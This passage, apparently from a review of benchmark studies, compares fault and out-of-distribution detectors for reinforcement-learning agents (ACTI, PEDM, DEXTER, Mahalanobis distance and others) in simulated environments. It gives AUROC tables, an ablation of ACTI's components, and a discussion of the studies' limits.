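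| PEDM | Yes | No | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 | 222 |
| Forward reconstruction error | Yes | No | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| DEXTER | No | Yes | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 | 18,439 |
| DEXTER+C | No | Yes | 0.900 | 28.5% | 131.8 | 18,439 |
| Time-series features | No | Yes | 0.898 | 22.1% | 38.9 | 14 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Yes | No | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 | 2.9 |
| Occupancy | Yes | Yes | 0.862 | 35.0% | 59.9 | 0.3 |
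| Autoencoder | No | No | 0.861 | 32.9% | 30.7 | 0.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | No | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 | 0.04 |
| CUSUM | No | Yes | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 | 2.6 |
| Kernel density estimation | No | No | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 | 38 |
| Lyapunov divergence | No | Yes | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 | 15 |

ACTI leads PEDM by 0.041 (95 per cent interval 0.037 to 0.044). Mittag and colleagues tested this lead by taking the difference between the two detectors for each policy. If the detectors were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the test repeatedly flips the signs at random and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one. This almost never happened (p = 0.00003, corrected for three comparisons). The 1.4-step difference in delay was not significant.

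Classical and RL-specific detectors overlap in the ranking. STI beat PEDM by 0.032 without receiving any actions. This report counts STI as RL-specific because it models transitions, but the same method would work on any series of measurements, even without an agent. The best classical detector, DEXTER, was only 0.012 behind PEDM and had a slightly lower false-positive rate. Ensemble disagreement uses actions but scored about the same as the autoencoder, which doesn't.

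PEDM's heavy computation improved its results little in these tests. Forward reconstruction error, which uses a single small dynamics model, takes a tiny fraction of the time and came within 0.006 of PEDM's AUROC. Time-series features were about fifteen times as fast as PEDM and had almost the same false-positive rate, but their detection delay was three times as long.

### The environment changes the order

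| Environment | Mahalanobis distance | Kernel density estimation | Time-series features | DEXTER | PEDM | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.753 | 0.816 | 0.913 | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.934 |
| Acrobot | 0.645 | 0.696 | 0.698 | 0.832 | 0.904 | 0.951 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.890 | 0.769 | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.969 | 0.986 |
| Ant | 0.916 | 0.652 | 0.964 | 0.951 | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| Humanoid | 0.959 | 0.666 | 0.974 | 0.958 | 0.981 | 0.988 |
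| Breakout | 0.797 | 0.693 | 0.879 | 0.838 | 0.805 | 0.909 |

PEDM scores higher than time-series features overall only because of Acrobot. Across the other five environments, time-series features averaged 0.938 and PEDM averaged 0.920. Acrobot may be hard for classical detectors because its pendulum swings through much of its range in normal operation, so an altered reading can still look ordinary.

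Kernel density estimation did better than Mahalanobis distance on the small LunarLander and Acrobot states, but worse on Humanoid, which has 45 readings. There it fell to 0.666, while Mahalanobis distance reached 0.959, within 0.022 of PEDM. Theory predicts this weakness of kernel methods in many dimensions, so July's third place for kernel density estimation is weak evidence of how it would perform on larger robots.

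ACTI had the highest AUROC of these six detectors in every environment. Its lead over PEDM ranged from 0.007 on Humanoid to 0.104 on Breakout.

### Weak and strong faults

Averaging over fault strengths hides most of the difference between the detectors. At the weakest of the five levels, AUROC was 0.923 for ACTI, 0.827 for PEDM, 0.809 for forward reconstruction error and 0.780 for DEXTER. At the strongest levels, the gap between ACTI and the others shrank to about 0.01 or 0.02, and DEXTER reached 0.962. An operator concerned only with large faults of these four kinds could therefore choose among several detectors based on cost and delay.

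This result conflicts with that of Nasvytis and colleagues, who found DEXTER better than PEDM on minor faults and worse on severe ones. In November, PEDM did better than DEXTER on the weakest faults. The cause of the disagreement is unknown. The two studies used different faults, and "minor" and "weakest" don't refer to a common scale. Nasvytis and colleagues also compared steps before and after fault onset within an episode, so score drift could have helped DEXTER. However, in the November null test, PEDM drifted significantly and neither version of DEXTER did.

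### Faults outside the main comparison

With only one live fault, the main ranking gives little weight to changes in the dynamics. Of the fifteen combinations of fault and environment that Mittag and colleagues report separately, ten concern altered dynamics or delayed observations:

| Fault and environment | Mahalanobis distance | Time-series features | DEXTER | PEDM | STI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
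| Dynamics scaling, LunarLander | 0.545 | 0.723 | 0.737 | 0.790 | 0.803 |
| Dynamics scaling, Acrobot | 0.537 | 0.621 | 0.766 | 0.948 | 0.936 |
| Dynamics scaling, Breakout | 0.835 | 0.917 | 0.874 | 0.727 | 0.890 |
| Gradual drift, LunarLander | 0.533 | 0.657 | 0.679 | 0.729 | 0.720 |
| Gradual drift, Acrobot | 0.522 | 0.584 | 0.707 | 0.894 | 0.879 |
| Gradual drift, Breakout | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.801 | 0.667 | 0.809 |
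| Action-conditioned dynamics, Acrobot | 0.501 | 0.490 | 0.545 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics, Breakout | 0.419 | 0.586 | 0.566 | 0.600 | 0.897 |
| Observation delay, LunarLander | 0.504 | 0.514 | 0.508 | 0.733 | 0.517 |
| Observation delay, Breakout | 0.482 | 0.515 | 0.639 | 0.540 | 0.662 |

On LunarLander and Acrobot, models that predict the next state have the expected advantage. Across scaled and drifting dynamics in these environments, PEDM averaged 0.840, DEXTER 0.722, time-series features 0.646 and Mahalanobis distance 0.534. This is the clearest evidence in either study for detectors that model transitions. PEDM achieved its score without combining evidence from several steps.

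In Breakout the order reversed, and even Mahalanobis distance beat PEDM on both faults. This is probably partly because the benchmark alters the screens instead of the full game state. Enlarging the change from one binary screen to the next could produce values that no real screen contains, which a detector that scores single states can flag. If so, the Breakout result reflects unrealistic screens as much as altered physics.

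Dynamics models can also do well on a sensor fault, provided it breaks the link between successive observations. When Mittag and colleagues shuffled some readings over time, PEDM averaged 0.919 over the five environments that passed the screening, above time-series features (0.835) and Mahalanobis distance (0.802) but below STI (0.973).

Using actions made the largest difference on LunarLander's delayed observations. STI, which doesn't use actions, was close to guessing at 0.517, while ACTI, which does, scored about 0.68. Most of the evidence there is the mismatch between states and recorded actions, which a live delay would remove. Actions made little difference on the action-conditioned fault, even though it is meant to test whether a detector benefits from knowing the action. On that fault, STI scored 0.897 and ACTI 0.894 on Breakout, and STI scored 0.622 and ACTI 0.630 on Acrobot.

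No detector ranked first in all fifteen combinations. ACTI and its two close variants ranked first in ten, PEDM and time-series features in two each, and DEXTER+C in one.

### Where ACTI's lead comes from

ACTI differs from PEDM in several ways at once. To find out which of them matter, Mittag and colleagues changed one part of ACTI at a time:

| Change | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay |
|---|---|---|
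| Average the last 20 scores instead of using only the latest | +0.040 | 4.0 steps longer |
| Calibrate each step separately instead of all steps together | +0.009 | 16.4 steps shorter |
| Give the models the action | +0.010 | 6.4 steps shorter |
| Add the reverse model | −0.002, not significant | 2.2 steps longer |
| Add the occupancy score | −0.001, interval includes zero | 4.7 steps longer |

The first two rows apply to the middle fault strength and the others to all five.

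The reverse model, the original idea behind ACTI, had no detectable benefit in these tests. When ACTI was compared with ACTI-Forward, which omits the reverse model, the 95 per cent interval for the reverse model's effect on AUROC was −0.004 to 0.001, so any benefit under these conditions is probably tiny. ACTI-Forward was also significantly faster and significantly better on a second measure of accuracy, the area under the precision–recall curve. A version with only the reverse model did about as well as full ACTI, which suggests that the forward and reverse directions carry nearly the same information.

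A detector that uses both forward and reverse likelihoods has to flag deviations of either sign. On Breakout, at the middle strength, the absolute deviation from the usual difference between the two likelihoods had an AUROC of 0.922. Flagging only high differences gave 0.491, and flagging only low ones gave 0.548.

Smoothing had by far the largest effect on accuracy, raising ACTI from 0.929 to 0.969 at the middle strength. Mittag and colleagues do not describe any smoothing for PEDM, and its deficit of 0.041 is about as large as ACTI's gain from smoothing.

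PEDM averaged 0.917 across all five fault strengths and 0.827 on the weakest faults, so it averaged about 0.94 at the other four strengths. Unsmoothed ACTI scored 0.929 at the middle strength, so the two detectors would probably perform about equally without smoothing.

The other calculation compares ACTI-Forward with forward reconstruction error. Both use a single forward model that receives the action, and the models appear to be the same size, since ACTI's pair has exactly twice the parameters of the single model. Forward reconstruction error scored 0.911 and ACTI-Forward about 0.960. The difference of 0.049 equals the measured effects of smoothing and calibration added together. The exact match is partly luck, because those effects were measured at one fault strength and need not add up exactly, and the two detectors also scale their errors differently. Still, it suggests that ACTI's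 advantage comes mostly from how it processes the prediction error, not from better prediction.

PEDM might not gain the full 0.040 from smoothing. The occupancy score is roughly a Mahalanobis distance with actions, smoothing and calibration added. It scored higher than the plain version on Acrobot (0.871 compared with 0.645) but lower on LunarLander (0.683 compared with 0.753). Testing PEDM with the same smoothing and calibration as ACTI would settle the question, but Mittag and colleagues have not published such a result.

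The small average benefit of including actions may not generalize, because it was measured with nearly deterministic policies and four faults, most of which also leave evidence in the observations. Mittag and colleagues suggest that actions might help more when policies behave more randomly, but testing this would require new policies and screening the fault strengths again.

### Limits of the two studies

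The same three researchers built the benchmark, chose its faults and designed the winning detector. They took precautions against favouring it, but they gave smoothing to ACTI and not to PEDM, an advantage that an outside group might have noticed and removed.

All the tests ran in simulators, without real sensor noise or worn hardware. Each fault began abruptly, or began to grow, exactly a third of the way through the episode, and no test combined two faults. The Breakout results depend on a single random projection of the screen, so another projection might have changed them. The main ranking covers only 24 of the 54 combinations of fault and environment.

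No independent group appears to have repeated either study. The closest outside evidence is the work on DEXTER and DEEDEE. Aljaafari and colleagues claim that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 24 of their tests with correlated noise, but in their own results PEDM led by 0.87 to 0.82 in one of those tests, which used strong one-step noise in Reacher's observations. They also report that DEXTER beat PEDM in all ten tests on Pusher, a simulated robot arm, including those with severe faults. These results support the view that a longer input helps, but the comparisons are within an episode, and the PEDM figures for correlated noise appear to come from Nasvytis and colleagues rather than new measurements.

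Neither of Mittag and colleagues' studies tests detectors that use classifier confidence, policy entropy, value estimates or deep generative likelihood. Both also omit RIQN and the conditional autoencoders of Prashant and colleagues. A low rank for Mahalanobis distance or kernel density estimation in these studies therefore does not show how classical methods perform in general.

Even Mahalanobis distance appears only in its simplest form, applied to raw states or to a random projection of them. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) describes a stronger version, the 2024 detector MDX, which measures the distance on the policy network's internal features. The usual version for images needs classes, and MDX uses the chosen action as the class. The 2026 paper itself measures the distance on a learned latent representation to decide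 when to hand control from the trained policy to a second controller. Either version might perform quite differently from a distance on raw states.

The KL bound of Zollicoffer and colleagues is harder to add because it needs an agent with a world model, and Mittag and colleagues' policies come from DQN and TD3, which don't learn one. A fair test would require training new agents, giving every detector the same experience that the world model received, and running every detector on the same faults.
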